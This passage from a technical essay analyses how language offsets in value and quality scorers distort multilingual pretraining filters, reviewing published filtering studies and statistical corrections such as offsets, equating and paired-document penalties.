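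Under the last standard, a tester can estimate how much of the drift is correct. Suppose English readers pass 50% of the English versions on authority, and B readers pass 60% of faithful B versions. Then 10 points of the scorer's 22-point gap match the gap between the two groups of readers, and the other 12 are error. This assumes that B readers are no more inclined than English readers to say yes.

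A language is also too broad to define an audience. Spanish readers include people in Madrid and rural Peru, and most Hindi speakers don't observe Brahmin mourning customs. Anyone writing a rubric that relies on an audience has to specify which audience and how to handle disagreement within it.

The wording of each criterion also matters. The authority question could read, "Does the document present obeying or respecting rightful authority as good? Ignore polite forms that the language requires." The fairness question should say whether fairness means equal shares, rewards in proportion to merit, or either. With these additions, bilingual readers can decide whether the score of a B text with deferential endings reflects a scorer error or a real difference in content, without each relying on their own idea of respect.

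If a filter applies one cut-off to every language, a fixed definition is the easiest standard to test, because it doesn't require a new panel of ordinary readers for each audience. But a team that works only in English may mistake its own norms for universal ones when it writes the definition. Readers from several language communities should therefore try applying the definition to documents originally written in their languages before the developer finalizes the wording.

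## What a shift in scores does to a multilingual pretraining filter

If a rubric uses one fixed definition for every language, a language effect in the scores is an error. The harm depends on how the filter uses the scores. An offset of 0.25 points makes a modest difference if the filter keeps half of its documents, but if the filter is very strict, the offset can increase the amount of text a language contributes by 70%.

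### From an offset to an acceptance rate

In the example with 400 pairs, the English versions average 2.80 with a standard deviation of 1.2. If we treat the scores as continuous and assume that they follow a bell curve, the top 10% begins 1.28 standard deviations above the average:

cut-off = 2.80 + 1.28 × 1.2 = 4.34

The versions in language B average 3.15, so the same cut-off is only 0.99 standard deviations above their average. It keeps 16.1% of them, although they are the same documents.

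Part of that 0.35-point offset came from translation. For native documents, the crossed design gave an offset of 0.25, which raises the acceptance rate in B to 14.2%. The filter would keep about 14,200 of every 100,000 documents written in B, compared with 10,000 of every 100,000 English documents with the same range of value content. The 95% interval for the offset, 0.19 to 0.31, corresponds to acceptance rates in B of 13.1% to 15.3%.

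For a classifier whose scores have a standard deviation of only 0.8, the same offset of 0.25 would raise the acceptance rate from 10% to 16.6%. A narrower spread of scores can also remove much of a language's text, even without an offset. If B had the same average as English but a standard deviation of 1.0, only 6.2% of B documents would pass.

The bell curve is a simplifying assumption. It puts about 3% of the English scores above the rubric's maximum of 5, and real scores often pile up near zero. A developer with real scores can instead add the measured offset to every English score and count how many more documents pass.

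The same calculation shows that the equivalence margin of 0.20 was too loose for this filter. With an offset of 0.20, the filter would accept 13.2% of B documents, almost a third higher than the English rate. Keeping the acceptance rate between 9% and 11% would require a margin of about 0.07. At that margin, a tester would need about 1,800 pairs to have a 90% chance of passing the equivalence test if the true offset were zero.

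### Why strict filters magnify small offsets

| Share kept in English | Share kept in B, offset 0.25 | B relative to English | Share kept in B, offset 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58.3% | 1.17 | 61.5% |
| 20% | 26.3% | 1.32 | 29.1% |
| 10% | 14.2% | 1.42 | 16.1% |
| 5% | 7.5% | 1.51 | 8.8% |
| 1% | 1.7% | 1.71 | 2.1% |

In percentage points, the offset has its largest effect on the loosest filter, because most documents score near the average. But the language mix depends on the ratio, which grows as the filter becomes stricter. For a small offset:

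extra share kept ≈ (offset ÷ standard deviation) × height of the bell curve at the cut-off

The curve's height falls by a factor of about 15, from 0.40 at the average to 0.027 at the cut-off for the top 1%. The share of documents above the cut-off falls by a factor of 50, from 50% to 1%. As the filter gets stricter, documents that pass only because of an offset therefore make up a larger share of what it keeps.

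### Scores as sampling weights

A developer can also keep every document and use each document's score to decide how often it appears in training. This may suit value scores, since Tice and colleagues found that adding good documents had a larger effect than filtering.

The simplest weight is the score itself. B documents would then get 1.09 times as much weight as English ones (3.05 ÷ 2.80). The percentage increase would be largest for documents with little value content. A document that scores 1 in English would score 1.25 in B and gain 25%, while one that scores 4 would gain 6%.

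Another option makes the weight grow exponentially:

weight = e^(strength × score)

An offset of 0.25 multiplies the weight of every B document by 1.28 at a strength of 1, and by 1.65 at a strength of 2. Greater strength therefore works like a stricter filter. But the factor is the same for every B document, so their relative weights don't change, and the developer can correct for the offset by holding each language's total weight fixed. This doesn't work for compression, which makes the weights of good and bad B documents more alike.

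### One threshold for every language

A global threshold applies the cut-off of 4.34 to every document. This lets languages contribute different amounts of text if they really have different amounts of good text, but scorer bias can also cause these differences.

Suppose 80% of the documents in a pool are in English and 20% are in B, and the documents in both languages have the same value content and average length. After filtering with an offset of 0.25, B makes up 26% of the kept text. With an offset of −0.25, 6.8% of B documents would pass and B's share would fall to 15%. Zhou, Resck and colleagues measured acceptance-rate gaps of up to 43 points for reward models, so real shifts may be much larger.

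The value content of the kept text also becomes uneven. With an offset of 0.25, a B document passes if its English version would score 4.09, so the filter applies a lower standard to B and keeps extra documents. Authority accounted for 63% of the offset in the translated pairs. If native documents follow the same pattern, many of the extra B documents will have passed because of a doubtful point for respecting authority.

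### A separate threshold for each language

With per-language thresholds, the developer raises the cut-off in B to 4.59, and 10% of the documents pass in both languages. A uniform offset then has no effect, even if nobody has measured it. However, this approach assumes that the same proportion of documents is suitable in every language.

Suppose 15% of the documents in language C and 5% of those in language D are suitable, perhaps because the crawl of D contains more advertising. The scorer ranks documents perfectly within each language, and the developer keeps the top 10% of each.

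| Per 100,000 documents | Language C | Language D |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable | 15,000 | 5,000 |
| Kept | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Suitable but discarded | 5,000 | 0 |
| Unsuitable but kept | 0 | 5,000 |

The filter discards a third of the suitable text in C, and half of what it keeps in D is unsuitable. An unbiased global threshold would have kept the same total of 20,000 documents with no errors.

Even a biased global threshold could do better here than per-language thresholds. If scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1.2, shares of 15% and 5% imply that average value content differs by 0.73 points. Suppose the scorer also overrates D by 0.25 points. A global threshold that is right for C would then keep 7,500 documents in D, of which 2,500 are unsuitable, a quarter of the errors that per-language thresholds make. The two methods make the same number of errors only when the scorer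 overrates D by 0.73 points, as much as the real difference. The choice therefore depends on whether bias or real differences in content are larger, and comparing average scores of native documents can't separate them.

Per-language thresholds also don't remove document-specific drift. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, the correlation of 0.72 from the 400 pairs implies that only about 48% of the documents in the English top 10% would also be in the top 10% in B. Two runs of the scorer on the English text, which have a correlation of 0.91, would share about 70% of their top 10%.

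### Mixed-language pages and wrong labels

Per-language thresholds fail in the same way as offset corrections when a detector misidentifies a document's language. In the example, labelling a B document as English raises its chance of passing from 10% to 14.2%, which hardly matters if it happens to one B document in 20.

Errors in the other direction can overwhelm a small language. Suppose a detector mislabels 0.1% of a billion English pages and assigns those million pages to a language with only 500,000 pages of its own. Two-thirds of the pages under that label are now English. Suppose the scorer gives real pages in the small language an average of 2.30 and the English pages an average of 2.80. If the filter keeps the top 10% of the mixture, the cutoff is 4.20. Only 5.7% of the real pages pass, and 81% of the kept pages are English. The developer would see the expected acceptance rate of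 10% and no sign of the problem.

Many pages have no single correct language label. A forum may have English menus around comments in language B, and an essay may quote at length from another language. A global threshold needs no language labels, but the scorer may give a half-English page half the usual offset, all of it, or none. Comparing single-language versions of a document can't show which. A tester could find out by translating every second paragraph of some documents and scoring the mixed versions.

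### How existing quality filters set their cut-offs

Developers of multilingual quality filters have had to make the same choices. Their scores measure educational value or resemblance to informative text, not values, so their results show how cut-offs behave but not how much a value score would drift.

#### Percentiles instead of a fixed score

In *Judging Quality Across Languages*, Ali, Brack and others (2025) had 15 of their colleagues rate 511 English web pages for educational value from 0 to 5, with three ratings per page. They translated the pages into 35 languages and gave every translation the score of its original. Language models then scored every version using an English prompt. The researchers chose three models whose rankings agreed well with the human ones and trained small classifiers to imitate each.

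The translated pages are almost exactly the document pairs that a test of drift needs, although they were used to measure a different quality. But the researchers cared more about the order of the documents than their exact scores, so they judged the models mainly by rank correlation, which an offset doesn't change. Gemma 3 27B tended to score English pages about a point higher than people did, yet its rankings were among the best. Since the pages are public, anyone could score them and calculate an offset for each language.

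The three small classifiers' scores also fell in different parts of the scale. The classifier trained on Gemma's labels gave the highest scores and the one trained on Llama's gave the lowest, although their rankings correlated above 0.87. Ali and colleagues conclude that a fixed cut-off such as 3 is not generally valid. They set each classifier's cut-off at a percentile of its own scores and kept a page only if all three accepted it.

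The test of the filter compared 2-billion-parameter models, trained separately in 13 languages, with models trained on FineWeb2, a multilingual web corpus filtered with hand-written rules. With cut-offs at the 70th percentile, the new filter kept 15.8% fewer tokens on average than FineWeb2, and the final models did 7.2% better on benchmarks. At the 60th percentile, it kept 4.8% more tokens and the models did 4.6% better.

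The lesson about percentiles applies to any scorer, including one for values, but a percentile removes a difference between languages only if the developer calculates it separately for each language. The paper gives a percentile for each classifier but doesn't specify whether it was calculated separately for each language. Compared with the hand-written rules, the stricter filter kept 2% more tokens in Arabic and 40% fewer in Thai. Those figures don't show how the percentile was calculated, because the rules may themselves be stricter in one language than another.

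The paper also reports that the Lithuanian pages that passed the hand-written rules have a much higher average educational score than those in other languages. The researchers take this as evidence that the rules work unevenly, but it could equally mean that the classifiers overrate Lithuanian. Scores on the translated pages would help distinguish between these explanations.

#### Cut-offs that depend on the amount of text

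Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) describe FineWeb2-HQ, a filtered version of FineWeb2 in 20 languages, in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*. They trained a separate classifier for each language to distinguish informative text, such as exam questions and answers to instructions, from random web pages. A score of 0.6 in German and a score of 0.6 in Danish therefore come from different classifiers, and nothing puts them on the same scale.

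The main experiments kept the top 10% of documents in Chinese, German and French, but 56% in Arabic and 65% in Danish. These shares were set to leave about 70 billion tokens in each language, so the cut-offs reflect how much text was available. Models with a billion parameters did better when trained on the filtered text than on the original. With the best filter, they matched the original's results on a test of general knowledge using about 15% of the training tokens. The gains were smaller in Arabic and Danish, where the filter removed less.

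The case for this rule is that a model needs enough text to learn a language and can learn grammar even from a dull page. The rule is harder to defend when the scores measure values. If Arabic documents had the same distribution of value scores as the English documents in the example, keeping 56% of them would lower the cut-off from 4.34 to 2.62, which is below the average score. The filter would have little influence on which values the Arabic text expresses. A developer short of Arabic text might do better to keep most of it and repeat the best documents.

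#### One classifier for many languages

In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) tested whether a classifier trained on many languages together would work better than a separate one for each language. They filtered French, Spanish, Chinese and Arabic pages and trained billion-parameter models on 103 billion tokens of the filtered text. The table shows average benchmark accuracy. The filters kept 56% of documents in Arabic and, unless marked otherwise, 10% in the other languages.

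| Language | No filter | Single-language classifier | Multilingual classifier | Multilingual classifier, 15% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 39.5% | 40.9% | 40.6% | 42.1% |
| Spanish | 36.4% | 37.5% | 38.6% | 39.0% |
| Chinese | 40.2% | 41.9% | 42.4% | not reported |
| Arabic | not reported | 37.1% | 37.6% | not reported |

The abstract reports a 1.2-point gain in French from the multilingual approach. That gain appears to come from comparing the multilingual classifier keeping 15% of the data with the French one keeping 10%, so the looser cut-off may explain it. At the same cut-off, the multilingual classifier did slightly worse than the French one. The researchers conclude that developers should tune the share they keep for each language.

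A classifier can also preserve the ranking but change the scale. In another experiment, they scored French pages with a classifier trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with those of the French classifier, but the cut-off for the top 10% of pages was 0.027 with the Nordic classifier and 0.045 with the French one. A developer who saw the high correlation and reused the French cut-off with the Nordic classifier would keep less than 10% of the pages.

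Models trained on French text chosen by the Nordic classifier averaged 41.5%, slightly above the 40.9% for models trained on text chosen by the French classifier. Turki and colleagues suggest that good text has features in common across languages, but acknowledge that the classifiers may have learned formatting, such as the layout of Wikipedia articles. Value classifiers may transfer less well, because an essay in favour of honesty and one in favour of useful lies can have the same layout, vocabulary and polish.

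#### Ranking six languages together

In *DAiSy*, Fan and Jaggi (2026) provide the clearest example of a shared ranking that changes the language mix. They trained small models on French, German, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and Italian text, selecting the top-ranked sixteenth of the available tokens throughout training. One method they compared ranked documents by how close their embeddings were to the average embedding of some target text.

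In one run, the pool contained equal amounts of all six languages, but 48.0% of the text this method selected was Portuguese and 1.1% was Chinese. Those shares imply that it accepted about 18% of the Portuguese tokens and 0.4% of the Chinese ones. If the scores in each language followed bell curves of equal width, the two averages would have to differ by about 1.7 standard deviations to produce those rates. Some of that gap could reflect real differences between the pages, but the researchers attribute the failure to the variety of languages and a weak embedding model.

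Their own method uses a scorer that learns during training which documents help the model most. It avoided the collapse in Chinese but still changed the language mix. With benchmark questions in all six languages as the target, it drew about 80% of its text from Chinese, which made up 50% of the pool.

### Why benchmark accuracy would miss the problem

These projects judge their filters largely by the benchmark accuracy of the models trained on the filtered data. That measure would be nearly useless for checking whether a value filter works differently across languages, because benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning and reading. A model can learn the same biology from a page that praises obedience as from one that praises independence. If a filter selected for honesty in English and deference in language B, models trained on the two selections could do equally well on the benchmarks.

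Average accuracy can fall only slightly even when a filter removes most of the text in one language. In the run where Chinese almost disappeared, average accuracy was 0.15 points lower than with random selection from the same pool on Global MMLU, and 1.75 points lower on INCLUDE, a set of exam questions with regional content. Models with 124 million parameters probably do little better than guess on such questions, so their accuracy has little room to fall. Fan and Jaggi found the damage by measuring how well the model predicted unseen text in each language. Its predictions improved steadily in Portuguese and became much worse in the other five languages.

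Messmer and colleagues trained a separate model for each language in most of their experiments. Such a model can show whether the filter improved on unfiltered text in that language, but not whether the filter applied the same standard in every language. Tuning the share of text kept in each language to maximise accuracy could hide an offset in scores completely, because the developer would move the cut-off without learning why it had to move.

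### Evaluations that would show it

The quickest check uses the document pairs and the filter's cut-off. With a cut-off of 4.34 and the offset of 0.35, we would expect about 26 of the 400 documents to pass in both languages, 14 only in English, 39 only in B and 321 in neither. McNemar's test on those counts gives a statistic of 11.8, which is clearly significant.

Native documents need a separate check. Readers who don't know the scores could apply the rubric to 200 documents from just above the cut-off in each language. If they find 80% suitable in English and 65% in language B, the gap is more than three standard errors. Reading documents from just below the cut-off would show where the filter discards good text. The developer should also report each language's share of the data before and after filtering, and how often the kept documents pass each criterion.

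To find out whether the difference affects the model, researchers would have to measure the model's values in each language. They could train one model on the filtered text and another on a random selection with the same number of tokens and the same language mix, then give both models translated scenarios like those of Tice and colleagues. Suppose filtering lowers the rate of misaligned choices from 40% to 30% in English and from 45% to 41% in B. The filter's effect is then 10 percentage points in English and 4 in B. These reductions are a better comparison than the final rates of 30% and 41%, because the scenarios may be harder in one language.

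A multilingual model could still apply what it learned from English text when it answers in B, which would mask the problem. Training another pair of models on B alone would show what the B documents contribute. Researchers would also need several runs of each kind, since Turki and colleagues found that changing only the random sample used to train a classifier moved the resulting models' average accuracy by 0.8 points in French.

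## Correcting scores and testing the correction

If the scorer caused the drift, the developer can adjust its scores, change the rubric, give the scorer only English text, or train a new one.

### Subtracting an offset

The simplest correction subtracts a constant from every score in language B. Translated documents scored 0.35 points too high in B, but 0.10 of that was an effect of translation, which doesn't apply to native documents. The constant for native documents should therefore be 0.25, the effect of the language itself. Subtracting 0.35 would overcorrect by 0.10, and with the cut-off of 4.34 the filter would keep 8.6% of native B documents instead of 10%.

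Subtracting the offset takes almost no work, but estimating it requires document pairs in both directions for every language, and a new estimate whenever the scorer changes. As Zhou, Resck and colleagues point out, subtracting an offset is equivalent to setting a separate threshold for the language, here 4.59. But unlike a percentile, an offset measured on pairs preserves real differences between languages in how much text is suitable.

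Subtracting a constant can't correct errors that vary between documents. In 100 of the 400 pairs, only the B version got the point for authority. If the two versions' other answers matched, the B version still scores 0.65 points too high after the developer subtracts 0.35. If all their answers matched, the B version now scores 0.35 points too low.

Subtracting a constant also leaves the ranking in B exactly as it was. The overlap shows how far that ranking differs from the English one:

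overlap = P(both versions are in the top 10% for their language) ÷ 10%

If the scores follow bell curves, the overlap depends only on the correlation and the share of documents kept.

| Share kept | Overlap between English and B (correlation 0.72) | Overlap between two English runs (correlation 0.91) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 86% |
| 10% | 48% | 70% |
| 1% | 29% | 56% |

Averaging five runs per version would raise the correlation to 0.77 and the overlap for the top 10% from 48% to about 53%, but it would require five times as many scoring calls. Most of the remaining mismatch comes from document-specific drift, which averaging doesn't reduce.

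#### Comparing several scorers

Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026), in *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, propose a correction that needs no human labels. Several models score the same items in every language, and the developer calculates an adjustment for each model in each language:

adjustment = model's average in the language − model's average over all languages − language's average over all models + overall average

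The developer then subtracts it from that model's scores in that language. The researchers tested this correction on preference data in seven languages with five models. The models' agreement with human preferences rose from 68.7% to 76.6%.

The adjustment removes only the differences between models. Suppose three scorers average 2.80, 2.90 and 3.00 in English, and 3.15, 3.25 and 3.35 in B. For the first scorer in B, the adjustment is 3.15 − 2.975 − 3.25 + 3.075, which is zero. It is also zero for the other two, so all three keep their drift of 0.35. Mahmood and colleagues state this limit and say that correcting a shared shift requires an outside standard, such as human labels. Faithful document pairs can also provide that standard.

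### Matching the whole scale

If scores are more spread out in one language than in the other, a constant that is right for average documents will be wrong near the cut-off. Test developers deal with this by equating, which converts scores on one version of an exam to the scale of another. The linear form matches both the average and the spread:

equated score = English average + (SD in English ÷ SD in B) × (B score − B average)

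Suppose the standard deviation in B were 1.0 instead of 1.2. A translated document that scores 4.15 in B would get an equated score of 2.80 + 1.2 × 1.00 = 4.00. Subtracting only the 0.35 offset would give 3.80. In the example with 400 pairs, the two standard deviations are equal, so linear equating only subtracts 0.35 and overcorrects native documents by the same 0.10.

Equipercentile equating matches the whole distribution of scores. If 10% of the English versions score above 4.34 and 10% of the B versions score above 4.60, then 4.60 in B becomes 4.34. This can correct scales that differ only at the top, but it takes more data, since only 40 of the 400 documents lie above the cut-off. The standard error of the B cut-off would be about 0.10, twice that of the offset. Totals from yes/no rubrics are harder to equate because they have only six possible values, so it's better to equate a classifier's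 unrounded predictions.

A regression line is unsuitable for correcting the scores, although it looks similar to linear equating. Predicting the English score from the B score gives a slope of 0.72, which pulls every score towards the average. A B document with a perfect 5 would get 2.80 + 0.72 × (5 − 3.15), or 4.13, which is below the cut-off, so the filter would reject every document in B. Linear equating would give the same document 4.65.

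Equating doesn't change the ranking in B either, so the overlap stays at 48%. It can also miss compression, because scores can be compressed even when the standard deviations are equal.

### Rewriting or dropping a criterion

Authority accounts for most of the drift in the example, so a developer might first add the instruction to ignore polite forms that the language requires.

A general instruction to ignore the language is probably not enough. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MuRating*, had GPT-4o rate the educational value of English texts and their Arabic or Spanish translations from 1 to 10. The prompt listed the text's language among the things that should not influence the rating. The averages of repeated ratings still differed noticeably between versions of the same text, especially for texts in the middle of the scale. An instruction that names the specific mistake may work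 better, but the developer has to test it.

Each new wording can change the English scores too, so the developer must rescore both versions of each pair. Testing one language with 400 pairs takes 800 calls per wording. If a small classifier does the filtering, the developer must then relabel its training pages and retrain it. For a classifier like FineWeb-Edu's, that would mean relabeling 460,000 pages.

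If no wording works, the developer can drop the criterion. Dropping authority reduces the drift in the translated pairs from 0.35 to 0.13. This is within the original margin of 0.20 but above the margin of about 0.07 needed for a filter that keeps the top 10%, and the total now runs only from 0 to 4. The developer also has to drop the criterion in every language, since a total out of 4 in B isn't comparable with a total out of 5 in English.

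The new total can no longer separate a page that teaches respect for a fair court from one that urges readers to defy it, if the two are alike on the other criteria. Restraint in using power now makes up a quarter of the score instead of a fifth. A developer who drops every criterion that drifts will keep the values that are easiest to score consistently, which may not be the most important ones to measure. Communities also differ on authority, so leaving it out could narrow the outlook that the filter favours.

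If the scorer gives a probability for each answer, the developer can take the less drastic step of raising the probability required for a yes on authority in B until the pass rate for faithful translations matches the English one. This keeps the criterion in the rubric, though some documents will still get the wrong answer.

### Translating every document into English

A developer can also translate each B document into English and score only the translation. The scorer then works in the language it was tested in, and the developer can use one rubric and one cut-off for the whole corpus.

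Translation takes a lot of computing time. Sabolčec and colleagues used the open model Qwen3-32B to translate a random 0.1% of the web pages in 100 languages, about 5 million documents, which took about 750 hours on H100 graphics processors. At that rate, translating all the pages would take about 750,000 hours, more than 20 times what they used to train all their language models.

Translating documents before scoring also replaces one offset with another. In the crossed design, a native B document scored in English translation gets its content score plus the translated-text effect. English originals don't have that effect, so the B documents would score 0.10 too high, and 11.5% would pass instead of 10%. That is closer to the target than the 14.2% that pass without correction, but a well-estimated offset would get slightly closer.

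#### Judging in translation and in the original

The best direct comparison of the two ways of scoring comes from *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* The researchers tested eleven models in eight languages on scenarios in which a government restricts a right, for example by detaining suspects without charge. They translated the non-English answers into English, and GPT-4.1 rated every answer from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

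The researchers had Gemma 3 27B rate answers both in the original language and in English translation. For most combinations of language and model, the two sets of ratings had a low Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure that is zero when two distributions are identical. However, English translations of Zulu answers got higher endorsement ratings on average than the originals, and more of their ratings fell at the extremes of the scale. The researchers suggest that information may have been lost in translation.

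That explanation is plausible, since Zulu also had the lowest similarity between the original and returned texts in their round-trip check, at 0.81, compared with 0.96 for Spanish. But Gemma may also handle Zulu poorly, in which case its ratings of the originals would be the less accurate ones. Telling which explanation is right would require ratings by Zulu speakers.

Low divergence is also weaker evidence than it seems, because individual ratings can change in opposite directions and leave the distribution unchanged. The check used a different judge from the main study and covered short answers about policy, not web pages.

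#### How translating first can hide drift

Suppose a developer translates all B text into English and then runs the test on document pairs. The scorer receives an English original and an English translation of its B version. If the translator is consistent, the two texts are nearly the same and the drift is close to zero. The scorer passes, but the test doesn't compare its scores with how anyone reads the B text.

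In a Korean story, a son who has always used respectful verb endings with his father might drop them during an argument. Korean readers will notice that this is seriously disrespectful. The English version doesn't show the change in verb endings, so the score can't reflect the disrespect. The same error occurs in every story of this kind, and no comparison between English texts can reveal it.

Translating first therefore makes the English reading the standard for all languages. That may be acceptable if the rubric uses a fixed definition and the translation keeps everything needed to apply it. But only people who read the originals can confirm that the translation keeps what is needed.

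### Training a classifier on scores for translations

A developer can translate a sample of the corpus into English, score the translations, and train a classifier to predict those scores from the original text. The classifier can then score other pages without translation.

Sabolčec and colleagues used this method for quality scores. They translated into English to keep the variety of the multilingual web in the training data, and because their translation models had worked better in that direction in early trials. They scored the 5 million translations with two existing English classifiers, FineWeb-Edu's and one from the DCLM project that distinguishes instruction-like text from ordinary web pages. They then added about a million English pages and, for each classifier, trained a small neural network to predict the English version's score from a multilingual model's embedding of the original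 page.

They then trained language models on the top 10% of pages in each language. The table gives average benchmark accuracy for models of three sizes.

| How the pages were selected | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules only | 38.5% | 44.0% | 52.9% |
| Separate classifiers for 20 languages | 40.9% | 45.0% | 53.0% |
| Multilingual classifier of Turki and colleagues | 41.2% | 45.1% | 53.4% |
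| Adapted FineWeb-Edu classifier | 41.4% | 45.0% | 53.2% |
| Adapted DCLM classifier | 40.9% | 45.3% | 53.4% |

The adapted classifiers did about as well as the best existing method, without needing examples of good text in each language. The differences among the classifiers are too small to rank them. The gains over hand-written rules are smaller for the larger models, but those models were trained on the filtered pages only in a final stage. By then, the largest had already been trained on 9.5 trillion tokens.

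#### Cultural knowledge

A classifier that learns from English scores might discard local content. To check this, the researchers trained small models separately in Chinese, Japanese, French and Portuguese and tested them on INCLUDE, the exam questions with regional content. Average accuracy was 36.0% with the adapted FineWeb-Edu classifier and 35.3% with the classifier of Turki and colleagues. A version trained only on English pages also reached 35.3%.

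They tested the 8-billion-parameter models on CulturalBench, a set of questions about customs in different countries. Accuracy was 61.6% with the adapted classifier, 61.4% with the multilingual classifier and 59.3% with the version trained only on English. The researchers conclude that the method doesn't introduce cultural bias by itself, as long as the English classifier and the embedding model have none.

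The averages support that for cultural knowledge, but the results for single countries are very weak evidence. On the French questions, accuracy was 57.1% with the adapted classifier and 64.3% with the multilingual one, which matches 8 and 9 correct answers out of 14. Questions about customs also can't show whether the filter removed most Japanese essays on duty to one's parents.

#### Languages outside the training set

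The researchers also trained versions of the classifier on fewer languages and tested them on eight, including Kazakh, Assamese and Basque. In each language they compared ordinary web pages with encyclopedia articles written by a language model. When a language was missing from the training set, the classifier still scored the articles above the web pages, but its scores were lower. Adding more training languages improved the results.

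Lower scores do no harm if the filter keeps the top 10% of each language. With a global threshold, the filter would remove text from exactly the languages the developer had no data for. The researchers describe the scoring as consistent across languages, which is true of the order of the scores but not of their level. They also generated the articles separately in each language, so they aren't document pairs, and the size of the drop can't be used as an offset.

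#### Training on pairs that should score equally

MuRating, the system that Chen and colleagues built, is the closest relative of this method. It starts from English and adds a direct penalty for drift. Four English raters first compared 300,000 pairs of English texts for quality. The researchers then translated texts into 17 languages with GPT-4o and assumed that the better text stays better in translation. They trained the multilingual classifier on three kinds of comparison:

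- 150,000 pairs of different texts in the same language
- 150,000 pairs of different texts in two languages
- 75,000 pairs that contain the same text in two languages, which the classifier should score equally

The penalty for unequal scores on the same text is:

penalty = −log(1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap))) − log(1 ÷ (1 + e^gap))

The penalty is smallest, at 1.39, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.63 when they differ by 1. Training therefore pushes the scores together, while the other comparisons stop the classifier from giving every text the same score.

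On 10,000 parallel documents, scores in different languages were closer with this training than without it, as measured by mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between scores. Unlike a correlation, this measure is affected by an offset, but it combines the offset with the spread of the differences. In the example with 400 pairs, the mean squared error would be about 0.93, of which only 0.12 comes from the offset.

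Chen and colleagues also compared the two directions of translation. Language models trained on the selected pages averaged 51.0% on benchmarks when the classifier's training texts were translated from English, and 50.0% when they were translated into English. This seems to favour the opposite choice to Sabolčec and colleagues', but only the from-English version appears to have used pairs in two languages, which could explain the difference. Both versions also selected the top 10% of pages within each language, so an offset between languages would not have affected the result.

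Because every training text starts as an English page, the classifier never learns from a sermon or an advice column first written in B. Training it to score two translations of an English page equally also doesn't teach it how translated text differs from native text. Chen and colleagues add that their classifier is weaker on narrative and creative writing because the English raters focused on factual content. This weakness matters for value scores because much of the web's value content is likely to be in stories.

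A developer of value scores could combine the two methods by labelling native documents in each language through English translation and adding the penalty for unequal scores on document pairs. The labels would still reflect the translated-text effect and the English reading of each page. B readers could score some of the originals to show how serious those two problems are.

### Retesting the corrected scorer

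Any correction will look good on the documents used to design it, whether it subtracts an offset or chooses among rewritten criteria. If ten wordings all have a true offset of 0.20, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard error of 0.045, the lowest of the ten estimates will typically be about 0.13.

The developer should set aside some pairs for the retest before trying any correction, keeping all pages from any one website on the same side of the split. The retest should repeat the whole test, including the checks on each criterion and on documents near the cut-off, because a change that fixes one criterion can make another worse.

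The retest also needs enough pairs. With a margin of 0.07 and about 900 new pairs in each direction, a scorer with no remaining language effect would have a 90% chance of passing. But if the developer estimated the correction from only 400 pairs in each direction, the correction has a standard error of 0.032, which lowers the chance of passing to about 64%. More pairs at the first stage would help as much as more pairs in the retest.

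Native documents need their own check, especially if the scorer works from translations. Readers of B apply the rubric to original B pages, readers of English apply it to original English pages, and the developer compares their scores with the scorer's. Suppose the scorer rates pages 0.1 points higher than the readers do in English and 0.3 points higher in B. The extra 0.2 is a sign of drift that the pairs may have missed, unless the B readers are stricter. A few bilingual readers who score pages in both languages can help rule that out.

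The report on the test should give enough detail for someone else to repeat the test and see the limits of its conclusions. It should never present an untested language as one that passed.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Pairs | Number in each direction, sources, genres and score bands, translator and prompt, how people checked the translations, and how many documents are missing |
| Scorer version | Exact model or classifier, rubric and its language, settings, length limit, and the noise between runs |
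| Margin | The largest harmless offset, when the developer chose it, and the change in acceptance rate that it allows |
| Offsets | The average drift for each language with its confidence interval, the spread of the differences, and the estimate for native documents |
| Criterion results | For each criterion, how many documents pass only in English and how many only in the other language |
| Cause | Whether the evidence points to the translator, the scorer or the readers, and which checks support that |
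| Correction | What the developer changed, which pairs they used to design it, and the results on held-out pairs and native documents |
| Languages untested | Every language in the corpus without its own test, and how the filter treats it |
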